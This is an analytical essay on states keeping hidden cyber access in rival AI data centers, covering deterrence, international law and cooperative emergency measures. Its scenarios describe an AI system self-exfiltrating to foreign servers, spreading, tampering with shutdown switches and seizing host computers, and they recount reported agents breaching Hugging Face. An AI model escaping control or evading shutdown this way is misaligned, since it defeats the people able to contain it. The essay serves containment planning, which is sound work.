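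A vague threat may have deterred an attack on the power grid, but it did not keep Volt Typhoon out of American utilities. Such threats can discourage a rival from using its access while leaving both sides with footholds to worry about.

### What would a public doctrine do to A's claim?

Suppose A adopts MAIM as official policy and also says that its foothold in B is only for emergencies. B now has to consider a third purpose for the foothold, which is to sabotage B's AI programme if it gets too far ahead.

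In the earlier example, B's analysts gave war preparation a starting weight of 35 and emergency access a weight of 5. They thought access confined to AI computing was 20 per cent likely if A was preparing for war and 80 per cent likely if A wanted access for emergencies. Suppose A's doctrine leads the analysts to add competitive sabotage with a weight of 20, and that such access is also 80 per cent likely if that is A's purpose.

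| Purpose | B's belief without the doctrine | B's belief with the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| War preparation | 64% | 26% |
| Competitive sabotage | Not considered | 59% |
| Emergency only | 36% | 15% |

With these invented numbers, both sides of the debate have a point. MAIM's defenders are right that B becomes much less likely to mistake the foothold for preparation for a wider war, but B also becomes less likely to believe that the foothold is only for emergencies. Whether this makes B calmer depends on how much it fears sabotage. A government that considers AI one industry among many might be relieved, but one that thinks whoever builds superintelligence first will rule everyone else might find the prospect of sabotage as alarming as that of a wider war.

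The doctrine also makes the word "emergency" less reassuring. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a state that lets AI systems take over AI research at full speed will probably lose control of them. Someone in A's government who agreed could sincerely call B's project an emergency while B's engineers still had it fully under control. If A used its access to intervene at that point, B would see it as sabotage of a successful programme.

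A published ladder could still be useful, but the example in *Superintelligence Strategy* has no obvious place for a dormant foothold. In the cooling plant, A has prepared for an open cyber attack, which is at the third level, but has so far done nothing that B could easily distinguish from spying, which is at the first. A and B could each state in advance how they would respond to finding such access, for instance by closing it and calling the other government before putting any forces on alert. Neither would have to reveal where its own footholds were or believe what the other said its footholds were for.

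## Does international law treat emergency access differently?

States do not agree on whether international law forbids footholds in foreign networks. If it does, State A might argue that its own foothold is lawful because A keeps it only for AI emergencies. No treaty deals specifically with dormant access to another country's networks, so whether the law forbids it depends mostly on customary international law. Custom develops when states consistently act in a certain way because they believe the law requires it. Governments hide most of their hacking, so lawyers have to rely heavily on what governments say about it. In his lecture *International Law and Cyberspace*, Visek (2024), then the US State Department's acting legal adviser, counted more than thirty states that had published their views. The African Union's 55 members had also adopted a joint position.

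### Intrusion without damage

Sovereignty gives state B authority over what happens on its territory, so state A clearly may not send police there to take control of a cooling plant. Governments disagree about whether A also breaks the law when it logs in from abroad with a stolen password and leaves everything running.

Britain's position is that international law does not treat emergency access differently. The UK Government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) treats sovereignty as a principle behind other rules, not as a separate ban on hacking. Britain applies the rule of non-intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other may decide for itself, such as its economic system. In *International Law in Future Frontiers*, a 2022 speech, then attorney general Suella Braverman gave examples of such coercion in the energy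 sector, including cutting power to homes and stopping power stations. All of her examples involve disruption, so on the British view a dormant foothold is probably lawful.

The United States comes close to this position without committing itself. An American legal adviser said in 2016 that remote operations on another state's territory were not automatically unlawful, especially if they had little or no effect. In 2024, Visek said the government was still studying when hacking breaches sovereignty. In the 2023 *DOD General Counsel Remarks at U.S. Cyber Command Legal Conference*, the US Department of Defense's top lawyer described everyday operations that include work "to prepare cyber capabilities to be used in crisis or conflict". She did not mention footholds, but a government that does this work has a reason to avoid a firm legal position.

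France's position is much stricter. Its defence ministry states that any cyberattack on French systems breaches sovereignty, according to *National position of France (2019)*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. Kenny (2021), in *France, Cyber Operations and Sovereignty*, explains that France's definition of a cyberattack includes malicious acts intended to compromise the confidentiality of data. Under the French position, A probably breached sovereignty as soon as it stole the administrator's password. Visek notes that a later French military manual may be more nuanced.

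The African Union has the simplest rule, which is that any unauthorised access by one state to computer infrastructure on another's territory is unlawful, however little harm it does, according to CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)*. The Union reasons that because states differ enormously in technical ability, allowing harmless intrusions would mostly benefit powerful states.

China likewise declares that no state may enter another's infrastructure without permission, or use computers to spy on it. Its list of wrongful acts mentions unauthorised penetration alongside disruption, damage and the undermining of sovereign rights, but it is unclear whether penetration alone is wrongful.

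The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international experts, has no legal force, but lawyers often use it as a starting point. Its fourth rule forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The Hoover Institution's *“Defend Forward” and Sovereignty* calls this rule banal when read alone, because the dispute is over which operations violate sovereignty. According to Opinio Juris' *France’s Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019), the manual's experts could not agree on whether operations that affect only data and leave everything working count as violations.

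| Position | Does harmless access breach sovereignty? | A's dormant foothold |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | No, because there is no separate rule to breach | Probably lawful |
| United States | Not automatically, and the question is still under study | Unsettled, but probably not a breach |
| France | Apparently yes, if the access is malicious | Probably unlawful |
| China | Yes, under its general rule | Unlawful |
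| African Union | Yes | Unlawful |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | The experts disagreed | Unsettled |

Visek finds general agreement among the published national statements that an intrusion must cause some threshold level of harm before it breaches sovereignty, which would favour A. But the African Union, which has more member states than he counted, explicitly rejects such a threshold. Visek also spoke for a government that benefits from one. It seems fairer to call the law unsettled than to say it permits A's foothold.

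### Would tolerance of espionage protect A?

A might describe its access as espionage, which states often practise despite condemning it publicly. The Tallinn experts concluded that peacetime cyber espionage does not by itself violate international law, although the methods used to carry it out might. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage* finds no general prohibition even on stealing trade secrets. interface's *Cyber Red Flags* suggests that states largely accept political espionage, but describes Volt Typhoon's campaign as more aggressive.

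The label only partly fits emergency access, because A gathers information so that it can shut down a data center. B could accept that spies will read its email and still object to outsiders having access to its data center's cooling controls.

Calling the access espionage would also make little difference in many disputes. A would not need the label if B took the British view, and the label would not help if B were an African Union member, because *Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) points out that the Union's rule also covers harmless spying. Most of the Tallinn experts considered espionage a breach of sovereignty only if it had harmful effects.

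### When is a foothold a threat of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening force as well as using it. The British statement says that conduct in cyberspace can be a threat of force if the threatened operation would have effects similar to those of a conventional weapon. B would therefore have to show that shutting down its data center would be a use of force, and that A has threatened to shut it down.

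Whether a shutdown would count as a use of force depends on the damage. The African Union's examples of force include destroying or permanently disabling critical infrastructure, so ruining chips might qualify, but a pause that B's staff could reverse in an afternoon probably would not. Other states set a lower threshold. Visek reports that Norway thinks digital sabotage of a power grid could count if it severely disrupted the functioning of the state.

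France goes further in one respect, holding that penetrating military systems to compromise French defences could be a use of force, even without physical damage. If B held the same view and used that data center to plan its air defences, it might not need to prove a threat. A would answer that it did not aim to compromise those defences. Its purpose could therefore matter, if B believed it.

Secrecy makes it harder to show that A has made a threat. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice considered whether a *signalled* intention to use force if certain events occur is a threat. A intends to act if a certain event occurs, but it has not signalled that intention and hopes B never finds out. B may well feel threatened if it discovers the foothold, but A still has not communicated a threat.

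States can also threaten without words. Russia massed troops near Ukraine in late 2021 while denying that it planned to invade, and argued that a state may position forces on its own territory as it wishes. Those troops were visible, whereas A's foothold is hidden. But A could not use Russia's argument, because the foothold is on B's territory.

B's case would be stronger if A wanted B to notice the access. American officials described the code in Russia's power grid as a warning, and American diplomats thought they heard a warning from China in Geneva. *Cyber-rattling* (2024), an article on whether prepositioning can be a threat of force, defines prepositioning as installing code on a rival's system for possible hostile use later. That definition would exclude much of what Volt Typhoon did, since the group relied mainly on stolen passwords. In *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar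 World*, Hurel and Mott urge governments to balance ambiguity against credible signals when deciding which red lines might involve a threat or use of force.

Disclosing its foothold is therefore legally risky for A, since a foothold can hardly coerce B unless B knows about it. If A announced that it would shut down B's AI systems unless B slowed their development, B could call this a threat of force or a prohibited intervention. The African Union holds that threats of intervention can amount to coercion, and that an attempt can be unlawful even if it fails.

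Even if the foothold were an unlawful threat, B could not necessarily respond with force. The UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs. States disagree about how early they may act. France, for example, accepts striking first only when an attack is imminent and certain. A foothold that might lie unused for nine years would not meet France's test.

### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

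In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms, and the General Assembly endorsed their report. Under one of these norms, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs the services it provides to the public. Visek stresses that the norms do not have the force of law.

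On a plain reading, this norm does not cover A's foothold, because the foothold has not damaged or impaired anything. B could argue that removing it would be disruptive, since the kind of clean-up CISA advised for Volt Typhoon's victims could interrupt a data center's services. But the norm concerns intentional harm, and A did not intend that disruption, because it meant for B never to notice the foothold.

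The reference to existing obligations narrows the norm further, because a government that already considers dormant access lawful can say that the norm does not prohibit it. B might also struggle to show that the site is critical infrastructure. A building used to train one company's AI model does not obviously provide a public service, although one that also runs hospital systems does.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 03* applies international law to a fictional case in which an intelligence service gets into a power grid's control system and later causes blackouts. It examines whether states have a separate duty to leave each other's critical infrastructure alone. The blackouts give the victim grounds for complaint under several rules. If the intruder had stopped after gaining access, the victim's case would depend on the dispute about sovereignty.

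States could close this gap by agreeing on a norm against the access itself. They can now discuss one in a permanent forum, the UN's Global Mechanism on information security. According to EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*, the Mechanism replaced a long series of temporary groups and held its first substantive session on 20–24 July 2026.

Progress in the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security has been slow. Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that an earlier organisational meeting ended without agreement on an agenda. *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), from NAMIB, a Russian information security association, reports that Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements in July. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists meetings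 of the mechanism's thematic groups for 7–11 December.

Global Partners Digital (2026) warned that the consensus rule could slow the Mechanism down if states read the rule as requiring unanimity. A ban on dormant access would then need support even from the governments most likely to have such access.

### The plea of necessity

If A's foothold does break a rule, A could try to excuse it by pleading necessity. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, allows this plea in extreme circumstances. Unlike countermeasures, which must respond to an earlier wrong, necessity does not require B to have done anything unlawful, so it is the natural defence for a state worried about an AI accident. In *The plea of necessity*, Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021) call it an often overlooked response to hostile cyber operations.

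The plea has strict conditions, and A's case looks very different depending on when it broke in.

| Condition | A breaks in years beforehand | A breaks in during the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| A protects an essential interest | Yes, if the danger is as great as A fears | Yes |
| The peril is grave and imminent | Possibly grave, but not imminent | Probably |
| A has no other way to protect the interest | Very hard to show | Perhaps, if B cannot or will not act |
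| The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of B | Probably, while the foothold is dormant | Depends on what else A's access affects |
| A did not contribute to the situation | Probably | Depends on the cause |

A's best argument on imminence comes from a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint project, arguing that the dams endangered its environment. The International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. It still rejected Hungary's defense, because the dangers were too uncertain and Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

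The danger A fears is less certain than the one Hungary feared, since A may not know which AI system will escape or when. Suppose A estimates a 5 per cent chance each year of an emergency in B. The chance of at least one emergency in ten years is then about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰), which is a very good reason to take precautions but is far from certainty.

A could reply that it has to break in early because there will be no time later. If that were true, it would help A show that it had no other option, but it would not make the peril imminent. The Commission's commentary also rules out the plea when other lawful means exist, even if they cost more or are less convenient. So A would at least have to explain why it could not ask B for access.

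Governments that accept the plea of necessity define it narrowly. The Czech Republic would allow it only when a state has no other real possibility, and CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes Germany as similarly requiring that the act be the only way. Norway describes necessity as temporary non-compliance with the law, which does not fit well with a foothold that A keeps for years. The African Union has reserved its position on the plea's limits.

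*Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* warns that states could easily abuse the plea of necessity in cyberspace, where incidents move quickly. It also quotes the International Law Commission's caution that necessity "will only rarely be available".

Necessity therefore favours a state that breaks in during an emergency over one that carefully prepared by gaining access in advance. If AI hacking agents can get into B's data center within hours, A has a better legal reason to wait for an emergency. A real emergency might excuse A's continued presence in the network while the danger lasted, but it would not excuse A's presence there in the years before.

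### Does a good purpose change the answer?

A good purpose makes very little difference to whether A's foothold is legal while it lies dormant. On the British view, A hardly needs a good purpose, and on the African Union's view, A's access is unlawful whatever its purpose. Purpose matters more in deciding whether A tried to coerce B or compromise its defences, but B would first have to believe what A says about its purpose.

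A protective purpose can carry little legal weight, as the Corfu Channel case shows. In 1946 mines damaged two British warships in the channel, off Albania. Britain then swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice held that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, even though it also held Albania responsible for the explosions. A could argue that its case is different, because Britain sent ships into Albanian waters while A's hackers stayed in their own country.

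Kenny gives a closer example from computing, a 2019 operation by French police and the security company Avast against a malicious program called Retadup. They set up a copy of the server that controlled the program, and 850,000 infected computers in 140 states contacted the copy and received an update that disabled Retadup. The police were removing something dangerous and apparently did not have the other states' consent. Kenny concludes that the operation violated those states' sovereignty under the rule France announced shortly afterwards.

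### Condemning a rival's access while keeping one's own

Kenny argues that a state cannot have both full legal protection against intrusions and full freedom to carry them out. Britain chose freedom by ruling out sovereignty as a rule, so when it accused Russian military hackers of a "flagrant violation of international law", two legal scholars asked which rule the hackers had broken. France chose protection, but its own police operations then appeared to break its rule.

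Suppose B has also prepositioned itself in A's power grid, and A publicly calls this unlawful because access alone breaches sovereignty. A then gives up its main legal defence for its own foothold in the cooling plant. If B finds that foothold, it can cite A's statement to demand that A remove it. B could also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps that a victim state may take to make the other state stop. If A instead says that dormant access is lawful, it keeps its defence but can answer B's foothold only with steps that are lawful anyway, such as sanctions or expelling diplomats. Washington faces the same choice over Vish's proposed red line against such access, because it has reportedly put code in Russia's power grid.

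A could condemn B and keep its own foothold secret. The International Court of Justice has held that frequent violations do not necessarily destroy a customary rule, so A's condemnation might still help strengthen the rule. But A would be breaking the rule every day, and it would lose much of its credibility if the foothold were exposed. China may already be in this position. If the American attribution of Volt Typhoon is right, China's hackers do what its published position forbids. By denying the access, China avoids having to defend it as lawful, but also makes it harder to claim a right to such access later.

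A might prefer a rule that bans prepositioning except for AI emergencies. B could then claim the same exception for footholds in A's AI data centers, and A would have to take B's word about their purpose.

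## Could an AI emergency abroad be handled without hidden access?

Suppose an AI system in one of state B's data centers has begun copying itself to rented servers in other countries. B's engineers have not noticed, but researchers in state A have found some of the copies on servers in their own country and traced the traffic back to the data center. They think the two governments have about six hours before the system has spread to too many places to remove. In this version, A has no hidden access to B's systems.

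*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the term "self-exfiltration window" for the stage when a system already acts independently but still depends on computers that people can identify. State A could warn State B, work inside B's network by invitation, use a switch that both states control, or cut the system off from outside. A could also have promised in advance to stay out of B's data centers, which would not stop the system but might make B more willing to listen.

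### A warning over a hotline

The simplest plan is for A to tell B and let B shut the system down. A's duty officer sends the internet addresses involved, the times of the transfers and a digital fingerprint of the copied files (a short code that identifies a file without revealing its contents). B's duty officer confirms that the message is genuine and calls the company that runs the data center. The company's engineers compare the details with their own logs. If the details match, the engineers disconnect the building, stop the machines and tell A, which checks that the traffic has ended.

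The two governments would have to agree beforehand on who answers at night, what evidence a warning should contain, and who in B can order a private company to shut down. These arrangements could determine whether six hours is enough. The times below are guesses.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation |
|---|---|---|
| A decides what to tell B | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| The warning reaches someone in B who can act | 2 hours | 10 minutes |
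| B's engineers check the evidence | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| They disconnect and stop the machines | 1 hour | 30 minutes |
| Total | 8 hours | 2 hours |

The Hugging Face incident shows why a warning from outside could help. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had compared server records as soon as Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI might have stopped its agents before they gained control of its research cluster.

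A can share its evidence freely in this scenario because it found the copies on its own territory. If A had learned about the system by secretly reading B's logs, it would have to choose between giving a vague warning and admitting to the intrusion.

Hotlines have worked between rivals. During the Six-Day War in 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged US ship. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. B might also answer but not believe the warning, especially if A had raised false alarms before.

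### What have the United States and China agreed?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel of this kind, which emerged from trade talks. Lim and Kok reported in September that the two sides had proposed notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security (*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first of its kind and said it took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

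Presidents Trump and Xi endorsed the idea in Washington later that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promised "to establish" a channel for incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel if B's generals misread an emergency.

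In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to impose new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

Most of the details that would save time in an emergency are still not public. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that official statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), also identifies a disagreement over who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

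The same commentary cites a CNN report that in spring 2026 an American military chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear parts to Iran, and that US forces nearly boarded the ship. Neither government has connected the channel to this story. But a mistake like that could start a conflict without any AI system escaping control, so the two countries might disagree about whether to use an AI hotline for it.

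Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent's account of the meeting, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention the incident channel. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

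### Access by invitation

B might want more than a warning if its own specialists could not find every copy. The United States already sends military specialists to search other countries' networks for intruders, on what US Cyber Command calls hunt forward missions. The host government invites the team and chooses which networks it may examine. The Americans bring their own equipment, work alongside local staff, hand over what they find and leave. A team did this in Ukraine in the months before Russia's 2022 invasion.

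These missions are too slow for A's emergency. The first one in Lithuania lasted three months, and even an urgent flight could use up the six hours. For invited access to help, A's specialists would have to be in B already, or B would have to create an emergency account for them in advance and keep it disabled. In an emergency, B could enable the account within minutes, watch what A's specialists did and disable it afterwards.

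The two states would first have to agree on which machines the account could reach, whether A's specialists could issue commands or only advise, and what information they could keep. The last point is the hardest, because a team that learns how to stop a data center safely also learns how to attack it. Hunt forward missions have mostly gone to friendly countries, and it is hard to imagine Washington inviting Chinese military hackers into its best AI data center, or Beijing inviting American ones into its own.

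Specialists from a neutral country might be easier to accept. They would still learn B's secrets, but B would have less reason to expect them to use that knowledge in a war.

### A switch that needs several keys

B could also let other countries take part in the decision without letting them into its network. Suppose A, B and a neutral state, C, each hold a digital key to a device connected to the data center's breakers. The device cuts the power only if it receives commands signed with at least two of the keys. In an emergency, A signs a command and sends its evidence to B and C. If either agrees, it also signs, and the device shuts off power to the machines.

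The mathematics behind such arrangements dates from 1979, when the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret so that any two of three people can recover it but one alone learns nothing. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives a different point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one person cannot tell where the line crosses the axis. Any two people can combine their points to draw the line and find the secret.

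The number of keys required is a compromise between speed and safety. Suppose that each state has an 80 per cent chance of approving a genuine shutdown within an hour, and that attackers have a 5 per cent chance of stealing any given key. If these chances are independent, the results are:

| Keys required | Chance of a genuine shutdown within an hour | Chance that attackers can trigger one |
|---|---|---|
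| Any one of three | 99% | 14% |
| Any two of three | 90% | 0.7% |
| All three | 51% | 0.01% |

Requiring two keys looks best with these numbers, but the chances would probably not be independent. If all three states kept their keys in the same make of device, one flaw could expose them all.

A publicly known switch would also be a target, because B's enemies would know that it could stop the data center, and an escaped AI system would have a reason to disable it. Gruetzemacher argues that shutdown mechanisms should fail safe, meaning that tampering with the mechanism disconnects the data center. This protects against an AI system that tries to break the switch, but it also lets an enemy shut down the data center by tampering with the device, without stealing any keys. If the machines instead kept running after tampering, the AI system could tamper with the switch to avoid being shut down.

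To reduce this problem, tampering could cut only the building's outside connections, and shutting off the power could require two keys. An attacker could still interrupt B's services, but B could restore them quickly and would not risk damaging its chips.

The states would have to agree on which buildings have the switch, what evidence justifies using it, how long a shutdown lasts and who compensates the other customers. Negotiating this could take years. B could also cheat by running its most advanced AI in a building without a switch. Still, B would know the exact extent of A's influence over the data center, which it could never know with a hidden foothold.

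### Cutting the system off from outside

A can do some things without B's agreement. It can order cloud companies in its own territory to suspend the accounts the system is using and save the copies as evidence. It can also tell network operators to block traffic from the data center's addresses, then ask other governments to do the same. A needs legal powers and up-to-date contacts for this, but it does not have to break into anything in B.

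A single company can suspend an account in minutes, while getting dozens of companies in several countries to act might take most of the six hours. Even a partial block could help, because the weights of a large AI model take time to send. At 10 gigabits per second, a 500-gigabyte file takes about seven minutes:

500 × 8 ÷ 10 = 400 seconds

At 100 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed, the same file takes about 11 hours. If A and its partners could force the system onto slow connections, they might give B's engineers enough time to notice the problem. But a system with a fast connection could send several copies before anyone noticed the first.

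It could also evade the block by sending its traffic through hijacked devices, as Volt Typhoon does with Silent Train. Blocking the data center's addresses would also cut off its ordinary customers abroad, some of whom might provide essential services. The original system would keep running in B whatever A did.

Gruetzemacher doubts that restricting two or three data centers would be enough once a system had spread beyond its first, since a system able to reach those could probably spread much further. A loss of control that one company could have contained might then require governments to restrict whole cloud regions or networks.

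### Shutting down in several countries at once

If copies are running in B, C and D, the timing of each shutdown matters. If C stops its copy at noon and reconnects the servers at three, while D is still investigating, the copy in D can move back to C. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containment, which stops a system from operating freely, from neutralization, which removes it. The system could spread again if governments lift restrictions before they have removed every copy.

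His framework includes emergency shutdowns at three levels. Data centers would have automatic switches, and national regulators could order shutdowns across an industry. Governments would also agree in advance on how to shut down systems in several countries at the same time or disconnect their infrastructure from one another. He compares the automatic measures to the rules that halt American stock trading when prices fall too fast and the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when it exceeds its safety limits.

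Those precedents are easier cases because a stock exchange can measure a fall in prices exactly, and one authority sets the rule. No comparable measurement exists for loss of control. Somani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, improve international coordination, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. The definition has to come early, because B is unlikely to give up control of its data centers if A can interpret the rule's trigger as it likes.

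Gruetzemacher would use automatic shutdowns mainly for accidents, such as AI agents that interact too quickly for people to supervise. For a system that is deliberately resisting control, he proposes measures that officials authorise one step at a time. In A's emergency, nobody yet knows whether the problem is an accident or deliberate resistance. Gruetzemacher leaves out detection, verification and most of the international politics, though he observes that a cross-border response would require "either coordination or unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty".

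These are researchers' proposals, and no group of states is known to have a working system for shutting down AI across borders. Even people studying more drastic measures seem to prefer that countries prepare together. Vermeer recommends that the United States plan with other countries before a crisis, and RAND's players wanted a back channel to Beijing.

### A promise to stay out

A and B could also promise not to break into certain networks, such as the power and cooling controls of large AI data centers and the computers that carry the hotline. India and Pakistan made a similar promise in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They exchange lists of these sites every January, even when relations are very bad.

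A cyber version would begin with each state naming the networks it wanted to protect. Each would order its hackers to leave the other's listed networks and stay out. If B later found an intruder in one of its listed networks, it would send the evidence to A, which would have a fixed time to reply. Negotiating the lists would take months at least, and the agreement would do nothing directly about an AI system with six hours to spread.

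It mainly helps by making a warning easier to believe. If B has searched its cooling plant for years and found nothing of A's there, it has a little less reason to suspect that A's call is part of an attack. But B cannot prove that A has kept its promise, and criminals or a third country could break in and leave B thinking that A had cheated. The list would also tell A which buildings B considers most important, though A probably knows about the largest ones already.

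A promise would be easier to keep if it covered only the controls for pumps and breakers. Both states want to spy on each other's AI research, so a ban on entering any computer in an AI data center would probably fail. The narrower ban would barely limit their spying, and it would cover the controls A would need to access to stop the machines physically.

### Do Buchanan's remedies carry over?

Buchanan proposed three ways to reduce the danger of the cybersecurity dilemma: stronger basic defences, more trust between the most capable states, and unilateral steps in which a state gives something up to make everyone's networks safer. But as Rebecca Slayton pointed out in her review, he had argued earlier in the book that unilateral restraint and similar signals fail to ease the problem in cyberspace. The recommendations are still useful here, some more than others.

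Of the remedies for the cybersecurity dilemma, basic defences apply best to AI emergencies. Buchanan noted that most successful intrusions use known flaws, which the victim could in principle have fixed. B can fix such flaws in an AI data center, and keep its cooling controls on a separate network, without any agreement with A. These steps make the data center harder for A to penetrate and harder for an AI system to escape from. In A's emergency, B's engineers would be more likely to notice the copying and to still control the breakers.

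Trust between states can make a hotline work faster, but the two governments in the scenario have only hours, so they would have to build that trust beforehand. Slayton also argued that some of the fear comes from within each country. Officials who say attackers have the advantage are often asking for more money or authority, and security companies profit from anxiety about hackers. Buchanan replied that competing companies often reach the same conclusions and that many researchers have no profit motive. Even so, an intelligence service responsible for emergency access would have its own reasons to argue that diplomacy is unreliable.

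Some forms of unilateral restraint may help more in an AI emergency than in the cases Buchanan had in mind. A government that reports a zero-day to the software maker also deprives an escaped AI system of a flaw of the kind that OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face. Stronger encryption, which Buchanan also suggests, would help less, because it does not stop a system that has stolen a valid password.

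### What if B refuses or has lost control?

The cooperative options look much weaker if B rejects the warning, or if the AI system has already taken over the computers that B would use to respond.

| Option | B refuses to act | B's own systems are compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Fails | Works if the line is separate and staff can cut the power by hand |
| Invited access | Never begins | Useful, because the team brings clean equipment, but only if it is already there |
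| Switch with several keys | Works only if the other states can outvote B | Works if the switch does not depend on B's computers |
| Measures outside B | Can stop copies abroad but not the original | The same |
| Promise to stay out | Does not stop the system | Does not stop the system |

A compromised host may still be able to stop the AI system, because B's leaders want it stopped and can send people to the substation to cut its power. The hotline has to run on equipment that the system cannot read or imitate, and the staff need printed instructions.

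Refusal is harder to overcome. A switch that lets A and C outvote B would solve the problem, but a government that expects to refuse would be unlikely to agree to install one. A could instead threaten force openly. According to MIRI's essay on MAIM, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023 that states sign a moratorium on advanced AI and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". With an open threat, B would at least know what A might do, but carrying it out could start a war.

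This leaves a real case for hidden access. If the copies abroad are under control but B refuses to cooperate and the original is about to send out more, a foothold in the cooling plant might stop the original without killing anyone, which none of the cooperative options can do. A government that thought millions of lives were at stake would find it hard to accept having no such option.

It might not work, though. Stuxnet probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have, according to MIRI's essay. The essay also describes exercises in which players representing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The essay's author had seen sabotage slow the projects but never stop them, although a short delay might be all that A needs.

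### Would a hidden backup make cooperation less likely?

Even if A kept a foothold only in case cooperation failed, B could discover it years before any emergency. B could then stop trusting A's warnings and refuse to discuss invited access or shared switches.

An example with invented numbers shows when the backup is worth having. Suppose that cooperation has a 60 per cent chance of stopping the system, and that a foothold B has not found would work half the time if cooperation failed. There is a 40 per cent chance that B finds the foothold first. In that case A loses it, and the chance that cooperation works falls to 20 per cent. A's overall chance of stopping the system is then:

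0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 56%

A would have done slightly better without a foothold, at 60 per cent, even ignoring the risk that the discovery starts a conflict. If the chance of discovery were 30 per cent, the total would be 62 per cent, and the foothold would help a little.

The result is very different if B is so hostile that cooperation has only a 10 per cent chance of working and none at all after a discovery:

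0.6 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 33%

In this case the foothold more than triples A's chances, because A had little cooperation to lose. Hidden access therefore looks most useful against the states that would find it most threatening, and least useful against a rival that is willing to talk, as the United States and China now seem to be.

A supporter of hidden access could reply that B already assumes A is in its networks, so a discovery would change little. That may be true of ordinary espionage. After Volt Typhoon, American officials kept talking to China and agreed to the incident channel, which suggests that cooperation can survive the discovery of a foothold. But the two countries are still negotiating about messages, and neither has been asked to act within hours on the other's word.

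Even if B never found the foothold, A could not count on keeping it as a last resort. If A warns B about the AI system first, B's engineers will probably disconnect equipment and change passwords, which could close A's way in before A knows whether B will shut the system down. If A stops the coolant before it calls, B's engineers, who have not noticed the AI system, will see an attack on their data center, and A will have to ask for their trust over the hotline a few minutes later.
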